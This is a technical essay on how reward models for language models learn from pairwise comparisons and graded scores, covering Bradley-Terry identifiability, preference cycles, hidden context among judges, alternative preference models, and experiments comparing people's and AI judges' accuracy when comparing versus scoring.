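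In 1957 Lester Ford showed that the scores are finite if and only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten a response in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using arrows from winners to losers, which must form a path from any response to any other. A single unbeaten response violates the condition, but so do less obvious patterns. If A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A and B always beat C and D, then every response has both won and lost, but the gap between the two pairs' scores still goes to infinity.

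A developer can make the graph connected by choosing which pairs to compare. Ford's condition also depends on the results, so a developer can check it only after collecting them, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. But because the Bradley-Terry model gives every response some chance of winning, repeated comparisons on a connected graph will eventually satisfy the condition.

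The usual way to keep the scores finite is regularization, a penalty on large scores, but the penalty then determines much of the distance between them. Suppose the only data is one comparison, which A won. If half the sum of the squared scores is added to the loss, the gap that minimizes the loss is 0.67, which means that A would win 66% of the time. With a tenth of that penalty, the same comparison gives a gap of 2.13 and a probability of 89%.

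### What a preference dataset for language models identifies

Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts has a comparison graph in at least 10,000 pieces. The ambiguity is therefore much larger than one overall constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write it as

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. Even unlimited same-prompt comparisons can't distinguish $r'$ from $r$.

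The pieces are also very small. HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's dataset of rated responses, has 10,161 training prompts, and all but one have exactly two responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared with just one other, once. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. With only one judgment per pair, the preferred response has won every comparison, so if each response had its own separate score, maximum likelihood would put an infinite gap between the two responses to every prompt.

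Reward models work only because of their shared weights, which the classical guarantees don't cover. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if a Bradley-Terry model fits the true preferences, minimizing the loss on unlimited data recovers the preference probabilities, but only for the kinds of pairs that occur in the data. For responses outside those pairs, the ranking depends on how the network generalizes. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that comparing two rewards is meaningful only if similar training comparisons connect the responses or their features.

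Sun and colleagues show that if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of a text's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), the differences between a neural network's rewards approach the true differences as the number of comparisons grows. Their error bound becomes very large for pairs where one response almost always wins, so they recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

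Shared weights also limit how arbitrary $c(x)$ is in practice. Liu and colleagues explain that in a reward model of the form $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, comparisons identify only the directions of $\eta$ that affect differences in reward. A feature that depends on the prompt alone, such as prompt length, cancels out when one reward is subtracted from another, so its weight can be anything. Comparisons do determine the weight of a feature that varies between responses to the same prompt, such as "answers the question", and the model applies that weight to every prompt.

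There is some evidence that this produces useful levels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used three reward models trained on pairs to select the top 30% of responses across 378 prompts. They then subtracted from each reward the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, and selected again. The subtraction preserved the order within each prompt but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. If the levels had been arbitrary, removing them should not have lowered helpfulness.

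A more direct solution is to compare responses to different prompts. If the link function is known and each prompt's own responses are already connected, N−1 well-placed pairs would join N prompts into one graph and leave only a single constant undetermined. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. They also prove that, when qualities follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so pairs of them get more accurate labels. Their proof assumes that a judge's accuracy depends only on the size of the quality gap, which seems doubtful when one response is a poem and the other fixes a bug.

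### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues also question whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry probabilities at all. For best-of-n sampling, though not necessarily for reinforcement learning, any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. Their ideal is a learned reward $\hat r$ that puts every two prompt-response pairs in the true order:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

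Nobody observes the true quality $r$, so *order consistency* is defined as the probability that the model's order agrees with an annotator's label. The analysis assumes that annotators choose the better response with a probability that rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the gap in quality grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this assumption.

Agreement with noisy labels can reveal the true order. Suppose that labels are right 75% of the time on every pair. A model agrees with 75% of a pair's labels if it orders the pair correctly and 25% if it doesn't, so the true order has the highest possible agreement, 75%. A model that agrees with 70% of new labels must misorder a tenth of the pairs, because its agreement is 5 points below the maximum and misordering every pair would lower it by 50 points.

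The paper's formal guarantee is much more demanding. The model must agree with at least a share $1-\delta\epsilon$ of labels, where $\epsilon$ is below 0.15 and $\delta$ is below 1, and annotators must be right with probability at least $\sqrt{\epsilon^2+1-3\epsilon}+\epsilon$ on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs. The model then orders at least a share $1-4\epsilon-\kappa-\delta$ of pairs correctly. For example, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the model must agree with 99.5% of labels and annotators must be right 97.3% of the time, but the model is only guaranteed to order at least a share $0.7-\kappa$ of pairs correctly.

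Whatever values one chooses, the guarantee requires the reward model to agree with the labels more than 85% of the time. In the paper's illustration of annotation quality, which pairs random responses from one language model, labels are right between 67% and 84% of the time across four settings. Even a perfect reward model would agree with the labels no more often than that, so the guarantee applies in none of the four. The simple argument about 75% accurate labels is a better reason to believe that order consistency works. It too covers only the kinds of pairs that annotators label, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt give no direct evidence about the order of responses to different prompts.

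Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to Bradley-Terry. Each comparison becomes two training examples, the winning response and the losing one, and the classifier learns to predict whether a response won from that response and its prompt alone. The reward is the classifier's log-odds of a win. This works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, because the model never has to process two responses together.

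The classifier learns how often a response wins, whereas Bradley-Terry also accounts for the opponent. If a prompt has only two responses and A wins 75% of the time, the classifier's log-odds are 1.10 for A and −1.10 for B. The order is right, but the gap is twice the Bradley-Terry gap. Unequal opponents can reverse the order. If A wins half its comparisons against excellent responses and B wins 90% against terrible ones, a classifier that learns these rates exactly will rank B higher, even if A would easily beat B. Under strong stochastic transitivity, choosing opponents at random from the same pool prevents this.

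### When graded scores preserve the order

Graded scores need assumptions of a different kind. Suppose that rater $j$ perceives a response's quality $q$ with noise $\varepsilon$ and reports

$$s=g_j(q+\varepsilon),$$

where $g_j$ is the rater's personal scale, an increasing function from perceived quality to a score. A reward model trained with squared error on unlimited data learns the average score of each response. If all raters share one scale and the noise has the same distribution for every response, a better response can't have a lower average, and it has a higher one unless the scale is too coarse to separate the two. Scores therefore give the order without any comparisons. They still don't give the distances in quality, unless we know the shape of $g$.

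Unequal noise can make average ratings put responses in the wrong order because rating scales have a top and a bottom. Suppose a response of quality 4.8 looks like a 2.8 to half the raters and a 6.8 to the other half. On a 1-to-5 scale it gets threes and fives, which average 4. A response of quality 4.6 on which everyone agrees gets only fives, so the worse response has the higher average. Comparisons are less vulnerable to this, at least when the noise is Gaussian, because in Thurstone's formula unequal noise changes how often the better response wins but never brings its win rate below half.

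The more familiar problem is that raters use the scale differently. Suppose a strict rater would give the better response a 3 and the worse one a 2, while a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 4. If the strict rater scores only the better response and the lenient rater only the worse one, the worse response gets the higher score, 4 to 3. If both raters score both responses, each rater's scores are in the right order, and so are the averages, 4 and 3. Randomly assigning many raters to each response also works, because the averages then approach the same 4 and 3. The risk of a wrong order is greatest when each response has few raters, and in the original HelpSteer dataset each had only one.

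*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that even when raters use arbitrary personal scales, estimators that use their scores can beat any estimator that uses only their rankings. If the strict and lenient raters each score one response, neither produces a ranking, but their scores are still informative. When the better response is randomly assigned to the strict rater, it scores 1 point lower than the other (3 against 4), but when it is assigned to the lenient rater, it scores 3 points higher (5 against 2). Large differences are therefore more trustworthy than small ones. The paper limits this argument to careful work such as peer review, since hurried crowd workers may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

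Graded scores can also connect prompts, which same-prompt comparisons cannot. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error for a prompt's $n$ responses into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2,$$

where $e_j$ is the reward minus the rating of response $j$, $\bar e$ is the average of these errors, and $\bar r$ and $\bar h$ are the prompt's average reward and average rating. Adding $c(x)$ to the rewards leaves the first part alone and changes the second, so the ratings determine the constant.

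That constant is useful only if raters apply the same scale to every prompt. A rater who adjusts for how hard each question is uses a different scale for each prompt. In HelpSteer's validation data, differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variance in helpfulness ratings, but in HelpSteer2 they account for practically none. HelpSteer2's raters may have judged each response relative to its prompt, or the average quality of the responses may really have been the same across prompts. The two datasets differ in responses, raters and rating procedure, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate the possible causes.

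## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model learn when preferences do not fit it?

Bradley-Terry training gives every response a reward even when no set of rewards could reproduce the judges' preferences. The meaning of those rewards then depends on who the judges are and which pairs the developer asked them to compare.

### When rewards can reproduce the preferences

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data, with no assumption about how judges think. A comparison dataset consists of triplets: a prompt, the winning response and the losing response. Let $T_x(y,y')$ be the probability that a randomly drawn triplet has prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. The share of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ that $y$ wins is then

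$$\omega_x(y,y')=\frac{T_x(y,y')}{T_x(y,y')+T_x(y',y)}.$$

These shares, which the paper calls the conditional preference distribution, are all the information about preferences that the triplets contain. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce every share exactly if and only if each response has a positive number $h_x(y)$ such that, for every compared pair,

$$\frac{T_x(y,y')}{T_x(y',y)}=\frac{h_x(y)}{h_x(y')}.$$

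The reward is then $\log h_x(y)$. In the earlier example, where A beat B and B beat C 75% of the time, the condition requires A to beat C 90% of the time. If A won only 80%, no rewards would fit all three rates, even though the ranking would still be clear. With only two responses to a prompt, the condition always holds, because some gap in reward matches any win rate between 0 and 1. Most preference datasets for language models compare only two responses per prompt, so they can't violate Bradley-Terry on any single prompt. A misfit appears only when a network has to fit the comparisons for many prompts with the same weights.

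The condition holds automatically if winners and losers come from separate sources. Suppose a developer takes the "chosen" response from a strong language model and the "rejected" one from a weak model, drawing them independently. Write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the probabilities with which the two models produce a response. Pukdee and colleagues show that the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

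A response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak model does gets a reward of 1.10. Because no judge compared the responses, any habit of the strong model raises the reward, whether or not readers like it.

The paper warns that Bradley-Terry may be the wrong model when the winning response is an edited version of the losing one, since the two are then far from independent. The suspicion is reasonable, but independence is a sufficient condition for Bradley-Terry to fit, not a necessary one. Suppose a dataset contains only comparisons of A with B, and A wins 75% of them. The winner and loser are not independent, because independent draws would sometimes pick A as both, but a reward gap of 1.10 still fits the data perfectly.

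### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no rewards fit, training finds the ones that come closest, where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single pair with true share $p$ and fitted probability $q$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is zero if $q=p$. For a true share of 0.6, a fitted probability of 0.5 costs 0.02, one of 0.4 costs 0.08, and one of 0.99 costs 1.18, so confident mistakes are by far the most expensive. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average logistic loss equals

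$$C+\sum_{x,\{y,y'\}} m(x,\{y,y'\})\; D\Big(\omega_x(y,y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the rewards and $m$ is the frequency with which judges compared that pair. A pair that appears ten times as often counts ten times as much.

One experiment used artificial preferences over 16 responses that fit Bradley-Terry, then added cycles. The cycles gave A some extra wins over B, B as many over C, and C as many over A. Each response gained as many wins as it lost, so its total stayed the same. The best Bradley-Terry scores also stayed the same, because they depend only on total wins once the frequency of each pair is fixed. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about equally close to the target with and without the cycles (a typical error of 0.07 and 0.10). The predicted preference probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average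 with the cycles and by 2.8 without them, and more data would not remove the extra error.

### One population, two orders

A Bradley-Terry model can fail to rank the majority's favorite response first, even when every judge is consistent. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B always beats C. If judges compare all pairs equally often, A collects 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins, B collects 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C collects 0.4. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to both B and C.

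| Pair | True share | Fit, all pairs equally common | Fit, B and C never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Learned order | | B, A, C | A, then B and C tied |

B wins every comparison with C, which pushes B's reward up and C's down. To keep A above B, the model would have to place A even further above C, and A doesn't beat C often enough to justify that gap.

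If judges never compare B with C, the model fits all the data exactly and ranks A first. It also gives B and C equal rewards, although every judge prefers B to C. Checking the fit would not reveal this error. A stays first until B–C comparisons make up one seventh of the total, at which point A and B have equal rewards. Above that share, B ranks first.

A, B and C could also be styles of answer, such as blunt, balanced and vague, spread over thousands of prompts with two responses each. The same conflict would arise for a reward model that can distinguish the styles, and the order it learned would depend on how often the developer's sampling happened to pair balanced answers with vague ones.

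B isn't obviously the wrong answer, though, because 40% of the judges rank A last and none rank B last. But the developer should decide which of these two ideas of "best" to use, and here the mix of pairs determines it.

### The Borda count and hidden differences between judges

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average share of wins against the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that Bradley-Terry training on unlimited, uniformly sampled pairs ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, provided the model can give each response any reward. This is because the model predicts more wins for a response with a higher reward against the same opponents, and at the best fit, predicted wins equal actual wins. (The paper adds a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the order.) With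 unequal sampling, the two rankings can differ. At the one-seventh point in the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 55%, yet their rewards are equal.

The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge received. Its main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

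Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points on average, but the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons and gets the lower reward. If the gain were 2 points instead of 20, mentioning the grant would lower the average value by 0.4 points, but the comparisons would be the same. No algorithm that uses only these comparisons can rank the two answers correctly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with hidden context, comparisons can't always identify even the order of average values.

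The proof assumes that a given judge always picks the response that is better for them. Noise in those choices would help somewhat. If the high-income users were nearly indifferent and chose the answer with the grant 45% of the time, and the low-income users chose it 99% of the time, that answer would win 56% of all comparisons. The paper also describes a case where the learned order does match the order of averages, which requires disagreement to have the same distribution for every response and to be independent from one response to the next. That seems plausible when disagreement comes from careless clicking, but implausible for politics or safety, where a few responses divide people and most don't.

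Training a reward model on comparisons made under different instructions can make it less accurate on each. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, judges compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The combined model agreed with 68.2% of the helpfulness judgments, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. In this dataset, a developer could avoid the problem by recording which instruction applied to each pair. That doesn't work when judges interpret the same instruction differently. For such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose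 reward models that output a distribution of values for each response.

The Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. In the 60/40 example, the majority gets its second choice. If those judges reported A, C, B instead of A, B, C, then B would win only 40% of its comparisons with C, and A would come first with a total of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. A contractor who labels pairs for an hourly wage has little to gain from lying, but users who know that their feedback trains a chatbot they care about might have more to gain.

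### Cycles, and how often real preferences violate the model

The majority preferences in the 60/40 example still form a ranking, but those of other populations can form a cycle. If a third of judges rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to show that pooled preferences can be intransitive even when each person's are transitive. For these judges, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

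One person can also produce a cycle when different aspects decide different comparisons, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on clarity; and B, C, A on brevity. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *ELSPR* (2025), on AI systems as judges, describes this kind of conflict between criteria and also attributes cycles to responses so similar that the judge can't tell them apart.

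*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations with random proportions of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% had a majority cycle. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions about how judges' rankings arise, the chance that some three responses form a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Both results are for hypothetical populations. Real judges agree that a correct answer beats gibberish, so a random mix of rankings probably overstates how common cycles are among responses of very different quality.

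Few studies directly test how well Bradley-Terry fits reward-model data, because a test needs at least three responses to the same prompt and repeated judgments of each pair. The closest evidence from human judges comes from public chatbot rankings. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) tested the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare answers from two chatbots. The Thurstone model fitted the top 9 chatbots well, but deviations became significant once 21 or more were included. These rankings average each chatbot's performance over many prompts, which may hide violations that exist among single responses or create ones that don't.

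*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) collected much denser data from AI judges. Seven open-weight language models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people in a moral dilemma about a runaway car, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each question was repeated in four wordings and both orders. The paper measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which every model with one score per item and a single link function satisfies. With the wording and order held fixed, sampling noise could not explain the shortfall for any language model on any set (p < 0.01). For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than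 the athlete.

That is good evidence that violations exist, at least in AI judges, which now label a lot of preference data. It is weaker evidence about how large the violations are, since even a small one becomes statistically significant with enough repetitions. Chawla and colleagues attribute the violations to a mixture of several consistent rankings inside each model, and such mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. However, the fitted mixture had effectively one component in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and item set, so mixed rankings can't be the whole explanation. The mixture fitted to human answers to the moral dilemmas had about 2.6 effective components.

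Separating the groups in a mixed population is hard with pairwise comparisons alone. If half the judges rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everybody guessed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise data cannot in general identify types of annotators and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In this example, full rankings would distinguish the two groups from guessing, because only two of the six possible rankings would appear. Chawla and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, plus some random choices.

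### Models without a single score

One alternative is a network that reads two responses together and predicts which wins. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but Fang and colleagues point out that the preferences among $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters, compared with $n-1$ under Bradley-Terry. For ten responses, that is 45 instead of 9. Comparing all pairs among 8,192 best-of-n candidates would also take about 33.6 million runs of the network, whereas a reward model needs 8,192.

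The General Preference Model is a compromise. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe how it gives each response a list of numbers $v$ in place of a single reward and computes the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ as

$$s(y,y')=v(y)^\top W\,v(y'),\qquad W^\top=-W.$$

The condition on $W$ ensures that swapping the responses flips the sign of $s$. With two numbers per response, $v$ can be a point on a circle, and $s$ is the sine of the angle from one response to the other. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 0.70. The network still runs only once per response.

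A fourth response that beats all three has no place on this circle, because it would need all of them within the half circle ahead of it. Huang and colleagues prove that longer lists allow such a response in some cases, but that for any fixed length some cycle leaves no room for it. They therefore add an ordinary reward back in:

$$s(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')+v(y)^\top W\,v(y').$$

Since the cyclic part is bounded, a large enough reward puts a response above any cycle.

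The gains so far are small. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a reward model must pick the correct response out of four, the hybrid model scored 57.6% against Bradley-Terry's 55.9% with a small language model, and 71.0% against 70.1% with a larger one. The pure General Preference Model scored between 55.3% and 56.4% with the small model and slightly below Bradley-Terry with the larger one. Removing parts of the hybrid changed its average by up to about a point, sometimes upwards, so differences of this size could come from details of the design. The benchmark is also a poor test of the benefits of modelling cycles, since most of its questions have a right answer.

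These models don't assign each response a single reward, so if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, "the best of the three" has to be defined some other way. Nash learning, discussed at length in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026), looks for a policy whose responses no other policy's responses beat more than half the time. For the three-way cycle, that policy writes each response a third of the time. In the 60/40 example, it always writes A, with or without the B–C pair. Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is needlessly pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent.

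Their own method has no opponent. It starts with a response $x$ from the reference model and replaces it with a response $y$, drawn with probability proportional to

$$e^{U(x,y)}\,\mu_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $U(x,y)$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $x$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of writing $y$. Repeating the step produces a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each response depends only on the one before, and the chain settles into a fixed distribution over responses. If $U$ is just a difference between two rewards, the current response has no influence on the next, and a single step gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF.

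In the 60/40 example, suppose the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, and let $U(x,y)$ be five times the amount by which $y$'s win rate against $x$ exceeds one half. After one step the probabilities are 39% for A, 49% for B and 12% for C, so B leads, as in the Borda count. After two steps A leads B by 48% to 39%, and in the long run by 46% to 39%. This fits the paper's theorems, which show that when preferences are close to a single reward, the first step approximates RLHF with each response's average preference as the reward, and the second step captures most of the effect of the part of the preferences that no reward can express. The theorems don't establish that people like the resulting answers better. The method also has to learn $U$ for pairs of responses, which requires more from the data than learning one number per response.

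### Do graded scores avoid the problem?

A reward model trained with squared error on graded scores learns each response's average score. Averages can't form a cycle, and the average for A doesn't depend on whether anybody scored B or C. If the scores measured each person's real gain or loss, the model would also get the Pell Grant example right. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this point to argue for regression on utilities.

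People report scores, and two people may use the same scale differently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. If the majority gives A a 4 and B a 3, while the minority gives A a 1 and B a 5, then B wins with an average of 3.8 to A's 2.8. If the majority also uses the whole scale, giving A a 5 and B a 1, then A wins with 3.4 to B's 2.6. We can't tell from the scores whether the minority in the first case cares more or just likes extreme numbers. Having everyone rate every response corrects for strict and lenient raters, but it doesn't solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

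Comparisons also raise the question of scale. The same paper proves that, if each judge's choices follow that judge's own values, a response's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in the judges' rankings. In effect, every judge gets a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge with the least at stake has as much influence as the one with the most. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread has a similar effect: it stops raters who like extreme numbers from dominating, but it also removes the extra weight of the students who need the grant.

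## Do people and AI judges err less when they compare or when they score?

A simple argument favors scores. Anyone with scores of 4 and 3 for two responses can turn them into the comparison "the first is better", but nobody can turn that comparison back into a 4 and a 3. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. If a response's quality $q$ gives rise to scores $s$, and somebody works out a comparison $c$ from the scores alone, then

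$$I(q;c)\le I(q;s),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It seems to follow that comparisons are at best a reduced copy of the scores.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to comparisons derived from scores. A person who sees two responses side by side can look directly for differences without scoring each one first. Their verdict may therefore contain information about quality that their scores would have missed, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

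### Seven crowd experiments

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 subjects to either score or compare. Subjects who scored gave a number, such as the share of a box that a circle filled or the distance between two American cities. Those who compared saw two items and picked the one with the larger number.

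To measure errors the same way in both formats, the researchers converted each subject's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. If people compared by scoring each item first, the two error rates should have been about the same.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
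|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Product taglines* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

*No correct answers existed.

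Subjects who compared items made fewer errors on every task and finished sooner than subjects who scored them. The times are for whole tasks, so they don't show how long each judgment took. For taglines and search results, the error rate measures how often subjects disagreed with each other, so it would be zero if they all made the same bad choices.

The advantage of comparing over scoring varies widely between tasks. People who estimated distances ordered them barely better than chance, and people did badly at counting spelling mistakes in both formats. The gap was only 2 points for taglines and 5 for search results, and with about 50 people per version, a 2-point gap could easily be chance. Taglines and search results are also the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers. The experiments refute the claim that scores must be at least as good as comparisons, but they are weaker evidence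 of how much comparisons help in reward-model labeling.

Comparisons can produce fewer errors per judgment and still give worse estimates, because each one conveys at most one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew at random five people who had scored and five who had compared, and estimated the true values from each group's answers. For distances, the comparisons gave about half the squared error (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced errors only slightly, the scores gave slightly lower squared error (0.350 against 0.358), but the comparisons still gave the better ranking. The paper also has a theorem on how low the noise in comparisons must be for them to be the better choice.

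### How scoring goes wrong

The researchers compared each subject's scores only with that subject's other scores, so someone who halved every distance would still get the order right. Differences in strictness between raters, the usual explanation for bad scores, therefore can't explain the results in the table.

A scale that drifts is more damaging. If a judge gives a good response a 3 early in the day, then becomes more generous and gives a worse one a 4, the scores put the two in the wrong order, even though the judge was never confused about which was better. A judge who sees both at once applies the same standard to both, whatever it is.

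Coarse scales cause a different kind of error, because judges have to round their scores and can give the same score to responses of unequal quality. Comparisons don't require rounding, although a judge who is allowed to declare a tie may still do so when one response is slightly better.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts for each of three categories of painting. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Differences between people can't explain this gap, because the same experts used both formats. Drift and coarseness probably both contributed. Each expert had to place 50 paintings on a five-point scale, so an average of ten paintings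 shared each score, and the ratings could not separate them.

The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage even with equal numbers of judgments. As a rough check on correctness, the experts also sorted paintings into high, medium and low quality after discussion. Given one painting from each group, rankings from comparisons put the three in the right order 92% of the time, versus 86% for rankings from ratings. The paper still uses ratings to place the paintings on a common scale, since comparisons within a category can't do that.

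A smaller study with eight participants, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), likewise found that comparing captions was faster than rating them and produced more agreement.

Judges may err when scoring partly because they usually see one response at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) asked annotators to score machine translations while showing them one, two, three or four systems' outputs side by side. Annotators spent less time per segment with two outputs than with one, and they disagreed least with three. Clearer guidelines and a color-coded scale reduced disagreement even when annotators saw a single output. Scoring several responses side by side is therefore an alternative to comparing two or scoring one alone.

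### Lawyers, rubrics and a known order

Accuracy is hard to measure without an answer key, and agreement is a poor substitute for it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore created the quality differences themselves, by prompting the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practicing attorneys then compared the outputs or scored them with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points.

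A single comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores, a difference of 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). A comparison also took less than half as long as rubric scoring. For whole tasks, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

Repeated comparisons help explain how 66.9% accuracy on single comparisons could produce a correlation of 0.908. The 1,530 comparisons amount to about 17 for each pair of outputs. If each is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Combining many rubric scores evidently helped much less, which suggests that their errors were not just random. The rubrics may have awarded points for features that all three quality levels shared.

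This is therefore strong evidence against these rubrics but weaker evidence against graded scores in general, because a lawyer who gives one overall mark out of 10 can consider whatever the rubric left out. The intended order also depends on the quality of the prompts that created it, although an attorney with over 30 years of experience judged the resulting differences realistic.

### Two formats, two verdicts

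If both formats measured the same thing with different amounts of noise, they should at least usually agree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons for the same responses, from people and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The order implied by the ratings differed from the comparison in 59.4% of human cases and 58% of GPT-3.5 cases. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

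That sounds alarming, but most of these cases are ones where only one of the formats produced a tie.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties in both | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Among the pairs where comparing and scoring both produced a winner, people's winner by score differed from their winner by comparison about a third of the time.

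However, different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, 13 in each group, so the human figures mix the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also measured disagreement among people who all compared. A fourth annotator agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side declared a tie. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Changing both the format and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing only the people. Two combined verdicts should agree more often than one person and a combined verdict, so the format probably has some effect, but far less than 59%.

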